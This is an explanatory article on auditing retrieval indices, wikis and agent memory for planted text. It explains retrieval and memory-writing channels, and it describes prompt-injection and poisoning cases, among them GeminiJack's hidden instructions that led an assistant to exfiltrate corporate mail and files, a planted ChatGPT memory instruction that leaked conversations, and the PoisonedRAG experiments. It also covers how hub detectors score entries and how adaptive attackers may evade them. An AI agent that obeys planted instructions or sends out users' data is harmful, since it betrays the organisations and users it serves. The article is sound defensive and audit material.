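# Auditing RAG indices, wikis and agent memory for influential documents from untrusted sources

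## How stored text reaches a model, and what an audit looks for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its general knowledge from training, and that knowledge stops at a certain date. It includes nothing about a company's holiday rules or yesterday's email. Developers therefore build systems that look up relevant text at the moment of a question and give it to the model together with the question. Any collection of text that serves this purpose is a store. It may be a searchable index of documents, a wiki that a whole department edits, or a memory log: the notes and summaries that an AI agent keeps and reads again in later sessions. (An agent is a system in which a model takes actions itself, such as sending mail or running code.)

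People other than the owner can often add text to a store, for example by sharing a file, sending an email, or publishing a web page that an agent takes notes on. Most of these additions are harmless, but a few could change what the model tells thousands of people or what an agent does with its owner's accounts. An audit tries to find those few. A large store can hold millions of entries, so auditors can rarely read everything. They need to know where harmful text would have to be stored to influence the model, which depends on how the model receives text from the store.

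### From document to prompt

Stored text usually reaches a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches passages relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its context.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole manual would be too long to give the model and would mix too many subjects. A forty-page handbook becomes a hundred or so separate entries, so a paragraph that somebody adds on page 31 can turn up in an answer without the rest of the handbook.

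A smaller model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "How do I get my money back?" and "refund procedure" have similar embeddings even though they share no words. The index stores each embedding with its text, and often with a title and a link to the source.

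When a question arrives, the same model converts it into an embedding too, and the system looks for the chunks that lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

In this formula, q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their direction. The value is 1 when both point the same way and close to 0 when they have little to do with each other. The system ranks the chunks by this value and keeps the best k, called the top-k. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the core mechanism of RAG and lists common additions, such as keyword matching alongside the embeddings or another model that re-ranks the results.

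Finally, the software pastes the text of those k chunks into the prompt, the full input that the model receives, next to the developer's instructions and the user's question. If k = 5 and the index holds 200,000 chunks, the other 199,995 have no influence on that answer. An entry that no query ever brings into the top k has no effect, however bad its content. The similarity formula doesn't take into account who wrote a chunk, when it was written, or whether it is true, so a stranger's paragraph is ranked the same way as the legal department's unless somebody adds a rule to prevent it.

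A wiki usually reaches the model in the same way. A connector, a small program with permission to read the wiki, copies the pages at intervals or after each edit and sends them through the same splitting and embedding. The indexed copy of a page can therefore differ from the page on the wiki. If a vandal changes a page and an editor changes it back an hour later, the bad version may stay in the index until the connector next runs. An administrator typically chooses the sources once, at set-up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes a report by the security company Noma, which explained that in one such product the system then has standing access to those sources for every user's queries. Anyone who can edit a connected wiki page can therefore put text into other people's prompts.

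### How an agent's memory fills up

Memory logs grow differently because the agent writes much of their content itself. According to Microsoft, an assistant may keep personal preferences, details of past projects and key contacts, and explicit rules such as a request to always respond formally. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which an entry can get into memory, based on what triggers the write and what determines the wording. Dash, Ge and colleagues also built a benchmark of attacks on such memories.

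The simplest way to write to an agent's memory is an explicit instruction. When a user types "remember that I fly from Gatwick", the agent stores exactly that, without judging whether or what to store. This is a weakness because the instruction can also come from a web page or email that the agent reads during a task.

An agent may also have a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of every session) to save whatever seems relevant or important. Any text the agent reads can then lead to a new note if the model judges it worth saving. Dash and colleagues point out that these policies tend to be vague, so the agent may save harmful text that looks useful.

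When a long session ends or nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the software has the model summarize the history and saves the summary as a new entry. Engineers call this compaction. The summary combines the user's messages, web pages and tool outputs, and the compaction prompt typically doesn't require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart.

Finally, some agents write up finished tasks as skills, which are procedures to reuse on similar jobs. They do this after an unfamiliar job, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user. Dash and colleagues consider a bad entry more serious in a skill than in a list of facts, because the agent follows a skill step by step, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

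In all of these channels except the explicit instruction, the model infers what to store, and Dash and colleagues call the results inferred writes. This complicates an audit because an entry in the agent's own words may still take its substance from a page that a stranger wrote.

Agents also differ in how they read their notes. Of the two agents in the study, OpenClaw searches its memory only when it calls a search tool, while Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. An entry in Hermes's persistent memory therefore reaches the model in every session, whatever the user asks, without having to rank highly in a search.

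### Why a model confuses data with orders

A language model receives the system prompt, the question, the fetched chunks and the memory notes as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. It cannot separate instructions addressed to it from instructions quoted in that text as reliably as a person, who would understand that "pay this invoice today" in a quoted letter is meant only for the letter's recipient.

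*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts models with databases. Attackers used to enter commands in SQL, the database's language, into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of the input is a command and which is data, so the database can never run the data. A model has no such separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV ordering the system to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system writes text that the model later processes and treats as an instruction.

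Developers use special tags to separate the user's words from the output of tools, and train models to rank one above the other. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when every line was tagged as user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2 percent where confusion about roles was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

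An instruction's position in the prompt also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different ways to spell the same field name. They placed these in the system prompt, the user's message, a tool result or a saved memory note. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When each had its own message, the range was 23 to 63 percent. By a keyword count, at most 2.92 percent of those replies flagged or hedged the conflict. The conflicts were harmless and the models were open-weight, so the figures may not apply to attacks on the strongest commercial systems. Still, they give an owner little reason to expect a model to point out that a stored note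 contradicts company policy.

The newest models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, nevertheless reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Both can be right, since the outcome depends on the task and on how hard the attacker tries. A planted entry also stays in place, so an attack that fails once may succeed when a later query retrieves it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters,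 labels and warnings as useful but not as a hard security boundary, which still seems fair.

A model that ignored every command embedded in retrieved text would still repeat false statements from it, such as a wrong price in a price list. Developers build RAG so that the model will rely on retrieved text over its own older knowledge.

### Planted orders, planted falsehoods and honest errors

Security researchers call it poisoning when someone adds or changes an entry in a store to steer the model. The entry is then a planted document. It may contain instructions, which makes it a stored prompt injection as well, or only false statements. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that an ordinary prompt injection typically stops having an effect when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may come back weeks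 later in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

In August 2024, the security research group Zenity Labs showed how a planted file can make an assistant repeat a falsehood. In its *RAG Poisoning*, an imaginary employee shares one Word file with a colleague at the same organisation. The file states that Microsoft has chosen Tamir Sharbat, actually a Zenity researcher, as its next chief executive. The colleague never accepts or opens the file, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, indexes it anyway. When the colleague asks who the next chief executive will be, Copilot names Sharbat as fact. It also displays the source, where a careful reader could find the file author's name, and Zenity Labs counted this as a flaw in the attack.

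GeminiJack, an exploit that Noma's researchers found in June 2025, targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, which can search an organisation's mail, calendars and documents. An attacker only had to hide instructions in a shared document, an invitation or an email. The instructions took effect when an employee ran a routine search that brought them into the prompt, and the employee did not have to click on anything. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the model then followed the attacker's instructions along with the employee's request, searching the connected mail and files for whatever the attacker had specified, and the results went to a server outside the company.

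Noma showed all this in a proof-of-concept video and called the flaw "an architectural weakness", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google resolved it by November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and its sister product Vertex AI Search work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products. Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and recommended inspecting every source that feeds an agent, including retrieved documents.

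Zenity's file produced one wrong answer to one question. The GeminiJack file could do far more damage, depending on how much the employee's assistant could search.

Many harmful entries are honest errors. For example, a page may still give last year's expense limit, or an agent's summary may drop the word "not" from a customer's request. Such an error can do as much harm as a planted falsehood with the same content, and an auditor often cannot tell the two apart from the text alone. The edit history may show which it is. Both need correcting, but a planted entry is also a reason to review everything else that came from the same account.

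### Scoring a search for planted text

Because nobody can read a whole store, audits rely on tests that flag suspicious entries for a human reviewer. Three numbers measure how well such a test works. The example below uses invented counts for a store of 10,000 entries, 20 of which are planted.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 84 | 9,896 | 9,980 |
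| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of planted entries that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged entries that are planted, here 16 of 100, or 16 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless entries that the test flags, here 84 of 9,980, or about 0.84 percent.

A vendor might report only the false-positive rate, which looks excellent here even though 84 of the 100 flagged entries are false alarms. If the store grows to 100,000 entries, still with 20 planted ones, and the test keeps the same recall and false-positive rate, it will raise about 840 false alarms to find the same 16 planted entries, and precision will drop below 2 percent. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the size of the store and some idea of how rare planted text is.

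Recall has a different weakness. Calculating it requires knowing where all the planted entries are, and nobody knows that for a live store. Researchers therefore plant entries themselves in a test copy, so a published recall figure applies to the kinds of planted text they thought to try.

### What an auditor asks of an entry

Auditors assess entries partly by their leverage, which is the harm to expect from an entry given how often queries retrieve it, how much it changes the output and how serious the effects of that change are. Leverage applies equally to honest errors and attacks, and it lets an auditor leave most of a store unread.

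Another question is whether the entry contains instructions. In an index of product manuals, a sentence telling an AI system what to do is out of place, so flagging it is easy to justify. In a memory log, it may be legitimate, since users do ask their assistants to follow rules. This check would not have caught the false fact in Zenity's demonstration.

An auditor would have caught that file by asking a third question: who wrote this, and does anyone vouch for them? Copilot displayed the author's name. The source is harder to identify in memory logs. Dash and colleagues find that current agent systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so an auditor may learn only that the agent wrote it.

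## Leverage: why a few documents matter more than the rest

An auditor who has time to read fifty entries in a store of 200,000 needs an order to read them in. Leverage, calculated here over a month, supplies one:

leverage = retrievals per month × change in the chance of a harmful output × cost of that output

Retrievals is the number of queries in the month for which the entry reaches the top-k. The middle factor, the entry's effect, is the chance of a harmful output when the entry is in the store minus the chance for the same queries when it is not. The subtraction excludes mistakes the model would make without the entry. Cost is the loss a harmful output causes, in money or another unit that allows comparison.

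The factors multiply because an entry does harm only if a query retrieves it, the model acts on it and the result matters. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) links the first two, noting that planted text often has little impact if it is retrieved but ranks too low.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's assistant answers 10,000 queries a month. Here are three invented entries from its store, with costs in pounds.

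| Entry | Retrievals per month | Change in chance of harm | Cost (£) | Leverage (£ per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | 500 | 0.01 | 10 | 50 |
| Planted hub | 3,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Planted page with false supplier bank details | 2 | 0.9 | 20,000 | 36,000 |

The glossary has a few outdated definitions that occasionally cause confusion. The hub is retrieved for 30 percent of all queries and sends people to the wrong help desk, which wastes about £10 worth of their time. Only two people a month ask how to pay the supplier on the last page, but the assistant nearly always gives them the false bank account, and a typical invoice is £20,000.

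The bank page ranks last by number of retrievals, behind a glossary that does almost no harm, but first by leverage, at four times the hub's figure. Its lead doesn't depend on precise estimates, since it would still rank first if its effect were 0.23 instead of 0.9, or if its cost were just over £5,000.

The same entry may serve both low-stakes and high-stakes questions. Suppose ten of the hub's 3,000 retrievals concerned £20,000 payments, with the same effect of 0.3. Those ten would add £60,000, while the other 2,990 would add £8,970. Auditors should therefore calculate the product separately for each kind of query and add up the results.

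### Popular, relevant or false

Popularity, which the glossary has plenty of, is only the first factor. Relevance, meaning a close match between embeddings, helps an entry get retrieved but does not determine what the model does with it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) proposes a separate Influence Score to measure how much each retrieved document affects the answer, because the usual evaluations of relevance and accuracy often leave that out.

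Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that a document can rank high in retrieval and still rarely change the model's answer. The texts they planted for comparison included some that only repeated the user's question and others that were strings of random characters an earlier method had tuned for retrieval. Each kind took nearly all of the top five retrieval places, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 1 to 6 percent of the questions.

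Useless text can also do harm by pushing out useful text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) added five documents aimed at one query, which made up 0.10 to 0.14 percent of the collection. With a retriever that combines keywords and meaning, a standard score for ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.183 on one collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 on another. The tests covered retrieval only, so they don't show how many answers went wrong. Still, an entry with no useful information can have leverage if a missing answer would do harm.

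Leverage is also distinct from falsity. A false statement about a canteen menu from 2019 has no leverage if nobody asks about it, but a correct German tax rule can have a lot if the assistant keeps giving it to staff in Austria.

### PoisonedRAG and its successors

*PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known evidence that a rarely retrieved entry can change a system's answers. Its main store held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. In each run, Zou and colleagues picked ten questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages at a time. Over ten runs, Google's PaLM 2 gave the invented answer to 97 of the 100 questions.

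They then asked 1,000 other questions. Planted text came up for 0.3 percent of these and changed none of the answers. When the planted texts exploited knowledge of the retriever's internal parameters, they came up for 0.9 percent of the questions and changed 0.4 percent of the answers. An auditor who sampled everyday queries and ranked documents by how often they were retrieved would hardly have seen these texts.

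The 97 percent success rate needs careful interpretation, because five planted texts could fill all five retrieval slots and leave the model nothing else to read. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted texts among the five, the attack succeeded 48 percent of the time with one, 76 percent with two, 84 percent with three, 90 percent with four and 100 percent with five. PaLM 2 is also long out of date.

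A success rate also includes answers that would have contained the attacker's chosen words anyway. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured the difference by running the same 100 questions with and without planted text. They used Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from more than one page. Without planted text, 17 answers contained the attacker's words. With one planted passage, 60 did, an increase of 43 percentage points. Because an answer can contain the words without endorsing them, a second model judged whether each answer endorsed the planted claim. It classified 35 as endorsing the claim and 9 more as uncertain. Using the raw 60 percent in the leverage formula would therefore overstate the effect considerably.

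Newer models remain vulnerable, though less so than PaLM 2 was. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the five-text attack on ten models from that year and measured success rates from 54 to 76 percent. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested the attack with a single planted document on later models. It kept only questions that the system answered correctly without that document, so the percentages below roughly measure how often the document changed a correct answer to the wrong one. Like the earlier figures, though, they count any mention of the wrong answer as a success.

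| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 66 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 46 | 35 |

Even at the lowest of these figures, 30 percent, the bank page in the worked example would have a leverage of £12,000, still more than the hub. The rate can also vary by model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), planted security advice succeeded in 46.7 percent of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93.3 percent with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios is a small sample, but a gap that large means that switching models may change the leverage of every entry in the store.

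A planted text's influence also depends on what else is in the store. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of the Natural Questions store by adding correct passages on the same questions. The attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 62 percent to 11 percent and then to 3 percent. Part of the drop came from retrieval. Planted texts held 96 percent of the top five places in the original store, 48 percent in the first expansion and 19 percent in the second. Those that were still retrieved had correct passages beside them. A planted page is therefore likely to have the most leverage where the store has little else on the subject, such as the bank details of a minor supplier.

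### Aimed at many queries, or at one

The two planted entries in the worked example use different strategies. The hub gets its leverage from volume, so its author needs a text that suits many kinds of questions. A false fact usually answers only one question, so an entry aimed at many questions is more likely to contain an instruction or an advertisement. The bank page gets its leverage from effect and cost, and its author only needs to predict one question.

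An auditor has to look for them differently. Hubs stand out in a count of retrievals, which makes them the natural target of the test-query methods in the next section. A page aimed at one question looks, in the same count, like thousands of legitimate pages about a particular printer or a particular form. Schneider (2026), in *RAG security*, advises watching for documents that come up only for a narrow range of queries. That alone would flag much of a normal store. Thornton's version adds a rough idea of cost by comparing how often an entry comes up for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones:

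sensitive share = frequency on sensitive queries / (frequency on sensitive queries + frequency on ordinary queries)

A value near 1 means that an entry appears almost only when the subject is sensitive. The genuine page on supplier payments would also score near 1, so the ratio can reduce the number of entries to read but can't establish that any of them is malicious.

How widely a document is retrieved depends on the rest of the store as well as on its own text, so the same page can come up for few queries in one store and many in another. Thornton planted similar pairs of documents in a security forum's archive and in a sample of Wikipedia articles. In the forum archive, roughly half of the pairs mostly stayed out of the results for harmless queries. In the Wikipedia sample, where little else dealt with security, the pairs came up for more than 90 percent of the harmless test queries on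 average.

### Three hard cases

Some agents, such as Hermes, copy their stored notes into every session. Every note is then retrieved equally often, so retrieval counts don't help to rank them, and it is more useful to ask which tasks each note affects. For example, a note might wrongly tell an agent to skip the second check on invoices. If three of 600 sessions a month involve invoices, the note causes a bad payment in half of those, and each bad payment costs £5,000, the note's leverage is £7,500 a month. Averaged over all 600 sessions, the effect is 0.0025 bad payments per session. An auditor who tested the note on randomly chosen sessions would need about 1,200 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing any harm. Testing it on five invoice sessions would give a slightly better chance.

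The harm can also last. Schneider describes a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted one instruction in ChatGPT's memory. The instruction persisted across sessions and made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

Pages are harder to score when they matter only together, as when an agent does damage only after reading all ten. An auditor who adds each page on its own to a clean store finds no effect and scores every page at zero. An auditor who removes one page at a time from the full store finds that every removal prevents the damage, so he assigns the full amount to each page and counts the same harm ten times. If instead each page is sufficient alone, removing any one of them changes nothing, and the removal method scores them all at zero.

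Redundancy looks like the more common problem. With five planted passages per question, Dahal and Xiong found that at least one was enough on its own in all 96 cases where the attacker's words appeared. They also tried 311 cases with passages meant to work only when combined with a legitimate one. Seven met their strict test with the small Llama model and none with a 70-billion-parameter model. In Thornton's tests with planted pairs, at least one document reached the top five in 36 of 50 attempts, but both did in only 19.

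The formula still works if the auditor applies it to the group. The retrieval count becomes the number of tasks that retrieve enough of the group's pages to do harm, and the effect becomes the change when all of the group's pages are absent. A system that retrieves five chunks once per question can't put all ten pages into one prompt, so the ten-page case mainly concerns agents that search repeatedly. The auditor still has to work out which pages belong together, and it is sensible to start with entries from one account or on one unusual subject.

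The third case is a correct page that somebody later edits. While the supplier's page gives the true account number, its leverage is negative because it prevents wrong payments. If someone changes a few digits, it becomes the £36,000 page, with the same title and the same two retrievals a month. Auditors can therefore also calculate an important page's leverage after the worst plausible edit. This second figure helps them decide who may change the page and which edits need immediate review.

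Official-looking changes deserve particular suspicion. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an assistant built on the United Kingdom's building guidance, which the government regularly amends, by planting invented amendment notices. The assistant repeated them in all 18 test answers, often alongside the correct value. Its tone gave little warning of errors. Planting false values in the store reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3.

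### What an auditor can measure

Retrievals are easy to measure. The system can log them, or the auditor can run queries through the retriever without having the large model answer them. But counts from a sample are least reliable for rare queries, which matter most in the worked example. A random sample of 1,000 of the month's 10,000 queries has about an 81 percent chance of missing both questions about the supplier.

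Measuring an entry's effect takes much more computation, since the model has to answer each question with and without the entry, preferably several times. With 20 answers per condition, 200,000 entries would take eight million model runs, whereas a shortlist of 100 would take 4,000. An auditor has to estimate the effect of entries outside the shortlist, and retrieval is a poor proxy for it. In the building-guidance tests, one planted passage per question was enough to get planted text retrieved every time, yet even five passages changed only 33 of 150 answers to the false value.

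The harm an attack does is a matter of judgement, and the attack's success rate is a poor measure of it. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on medical assistants, counts moderate and severe outcomes separately. When the attack was indirect, many failures concerned framing, citation or formatting, and the overall failure rate did not reliably follow the rate of severe harm. A low success rate can also hide serious harm. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which tested agents with tools, a filter reduced the recorded success rate to zero, but one run in fifty still reached level 4 on a severity scale that starts at 0. The direction of an error also matters, because a guard rail that is too low can kill somebody, while one that is too high mostly wastes material. According to He, planted text loosened requirements as readily as it tightened them.

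Coarse bands such as £10, £1,000 and £100,000 are usually enough, because costs within one store can differ by a factor of thousands. The retrieval count can miss documents that matter only for rare questions, since those questions may not turn up in the sample. To find these documents, an auditor can use the cost bands to list the questions whose wrong answers would cost the most, run them through the retriever and read whatever comes back. In the invented company, the auditor would ask how to pay each supplier and check the account numbers against the finance department's own records.

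## Retrieval frequency measured with test queries

Auditors can learn which entries come up most without waiting for users' questions by running a few thousand test queries through the retriever and counting how often each entry appears in the top-k. The count should expose hubs, which are entries retrieved for many different queries, but not entries aimed at one question.

Each query retrieves k entries, so the average retrieval rate across a store always equals k divided by the number of entries. With k = 5 and 200,000 entries, that is 0.0025 percent. A planted hub retrieved for 30 percent of queries comes up 12,000 times as often as the average entry. Some harmless entries are also retrieved far more often than average because of the geometry of embeddings.

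### Hubs that nobody planted

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared on. The average count is necessarily five. In three dimensions most counts were close to five. In 100 dimensions most points appeared on few lists, while a handful appeared on hundreds, although none had been designed to do so. The skewness of the counts, which measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, rose from 0.118 in three dimensions to 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

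Their popularity came from their position. A point near the centre of the data is closer to the other points, on average, than a point at the edge. For random points that follow a standard bell curve in each of d dimensions, the relation is simple:

average squared distance from x to the other points = |x|² + d

Here |x| is the distance of point x from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a typical point lies about 10 units from the centre and about 14.1 from the other points. A point two standard deviations nearer the centre, at about 8.6, lies about 13.2 from the others. The difference of about 0.9 is roughly one standard deviation of the distances between points. To make a list of the five nearest out of 10,000, a point has to be in the nearest 0.05 percent, and on a bell curve a shift of one standard deviation makes that roughly twenty times as likely. Radovanović and colleagues proved that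 the central point's advantage grows with the number of dimensions.

Real data form clusters, and in most of the 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, hubs lay near the centre of their own cluster more than near the centre of the whole data set. Skewness correlated more strongly with the number of dimensions in which the data actually varied (0.80) than with the number of columns (0.62). An embedding of 1,024 numbers may therefore produce fewer hubs than random points in 1,024 dimensions would.

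High dimensions also make rankings less stable. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) ran simulations with 500 artificial points and found that similarity scores bunch together as dimensions are added. The gap between the best and second-best match shrinks, so a slight change to a query can swap them. Test queries that differ only in wording may therefore give different retrieval counts.

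*HypRAG* (2026) measured retrieval frequency on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real web passages and search questions, by running 6,980 questions with ten results each. With one variant of an experimental embedding model, 97.45 percent of the passages never came up. The other 2,550 filled all 69,800 places, an average of about 27 each. This happened without an attacker, but it is an extreme case, and with so few questions at least 30,200 passages would have gone unretrieved under any model.

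Planted hubs can be retrieved far more often than natural ones. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, compared the two in image search, using 25,000 captions as queries. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a planted image ranked first for 21,136. In a collection of bird photographs, however, the planted image beat the strongest natural hub by a factor of only 1.9, so the gap depends heavily on the store.

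### How Cisco's detector scores an entry

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source scanner that Habler and colleagues built at Cisco, combines several measurements. It first chooses test queries. By default, half are the embeddings of randomly chosen stored entries, and the other half are the centres of clusters of similar entries, so that small subjects get some queries too. Auditors can add real questions if they have them. Habler and colleagues tested the scanner with 10,000 queries per scan and counted the top 20 results for each query.

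The scanner weights each hit by rank and similarity. An appearance at rank 1 with a high similarity adds more to an entry's total than one at rank 20, because hubs usually rank near the top as well as appearing often.

It then compares each entry's total with the rest of the store, using a robust z-score. The median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation: take each entry's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. In its usual form the score is

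z = (entry's rate − median rate) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In a store of 1,000 entries with k = 20, the average retrieval rate is 2 percent, ignoring the weights. If the median is also 2 percent, the MAD is 0.5 percent and one entry reaches 20 percent, that entry's score is (20 − 2) / (1.4826 × 0.5), or about 24. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

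The mean and standard deviation would work badly here because hubs distort them. If fifty of the 1,000 entries each had a retrieval frequency of 20 percent, the standard deviation would grow to over 4 percentage points and each hub would score only about 4. The median and MAD depend on most of the entries, so a few dozen hubs barely affect them.

The formula needs an adjustment for a large store. A scan of 10,000 queries with 20 results each returns at most 200,000 different entries, so in a store of one million, at least 800,000 receive no hits. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The software has to set a minimum for the divisor or leave out entries without hits, and that choice affects every score.

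The next measurement is spread over topics. The scanner sorts the test queries into clusters and calculates what share of an entry's hits comes from each one:

spread = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

The p's are the shares of hits from each topic cluster, and n is the number of clusters. This normalised entropy runs from 0, when all hits come from one topic, to 1, when they divide evenly. With four topics, if 97 percent of hits come from one and 1 percent from each of the others, it is 0.168 / 1.386, or about 0.12. Hubs that Habler and colleagues had aimed at all subjects scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06. The score means little without the number of hits, since an entry with only four hits, one from each topic, scores 1.

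The scanner also tests the stability of the 200 entries with the highest counts by adding a little random noise to the test queries and counting again. A central entry keeps nearly all its hits, while an ordinary page loses some as the queries drift away from its subject, so the scanner treats high stability as suspicious. But when Habler and colleagues used fifteen times the default noise, the hit count of one type of planted hub changed by up to 68 percent, and they present this instability as the way to detect it. The other type's count changed by less than 4 percent. Both unusually high and unusually low stability are therefore worth checking in an audit.

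Finally, the scanner adds the measurements, with weights of 1.0 for the z-score, 0.5 for dominance within one topic, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability. It labels every entry at or above the 99th percentile "high" risk, so one entry in a hundred gets the label even in a store where nobody has planted anything. The label helps reviewers decide what to read first, but it is not a probability.

For an entry that dominates a single subject, auditors can restrict the test queries to that subject and repeat the whole count.

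### How well it found planted hubs

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three stores and read only the highest-scoring entries. The alert budget is the fixed share of the store that they read.

| Store | Entries | Planted | Read (alert budget) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 5,010 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 90% | 90% |
| Food photographs | 5,010 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 100% | 50% |
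| Captioned photographs | 5,008 | 10 | 10 (0.2%) | 90% | 90% |
| Captioned photographs | 5,008 | 10 | 20 (0.4%) | 100% | 50% |
| Financial text | 5,005 | 5 | 5 (0.1%) | 100% | 100% |

On the food photographs, counting retrievals, the simplest measurement, found eight of the ten hubs at the 0.2 percent budget. Counting and spread together found all ten, while the complete set of measurements found nine.

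These are good results against an attacker who does not know about the scanner. Habler and colleagues created the hubs with a published method that does not account for the scanner, and they list attackers who adapt to it as an open problem. The 90 percent figure is therefore an optimistic estimate for an attacker who has read about the scanner, which anyone can download.

The count also works less well when planted text makes up much of the store, because the planted text then shifts the baseline. Habler and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted entry scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Across five collections, the average AUC of the z-score was 1.00 when planted entries made up at most 2 percent of the store. It fell to 0.97 at 5 percent, 0.92 at 10 percent and 0.82 at 30 percent. On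 a collection of program code, it was only 0.62 at 30 percent. Few attackers will plant that much, since even 2 percent of a store of 200,000 is 4,000 entries, and an owner should notice thousands of new documents by simpler means.

Habler and colleagues checked for false alarms by scanning a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything. The 99th percentile of the combined score was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. Planted hubs had scored 13 to 17 in the earlier tests, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating anything above 10. That threshold still needs to be tested with hubs planted among the million passages, which they did not do. The earlier hubs were in stores of about 5,000 entries, two of them made up of pictures, and a score depends on the median and spread of its own store, so hubs might not score above 10 in the larger store.

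In an independent test, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, used a simpler count, with stored documents as the test queries, and removed every entry with more than twice the median number of hits. This cut the planted share of the top ten results from 77 to 7 percent in one setting. In another, the share fell only from 93 to 92 percent, because users' questions retrieved the planted entries but stored documents used as queries rarely did. The scanner's default queries also come from the store, so an auditor who has real user questions should include them.

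### Checking a document before it enters

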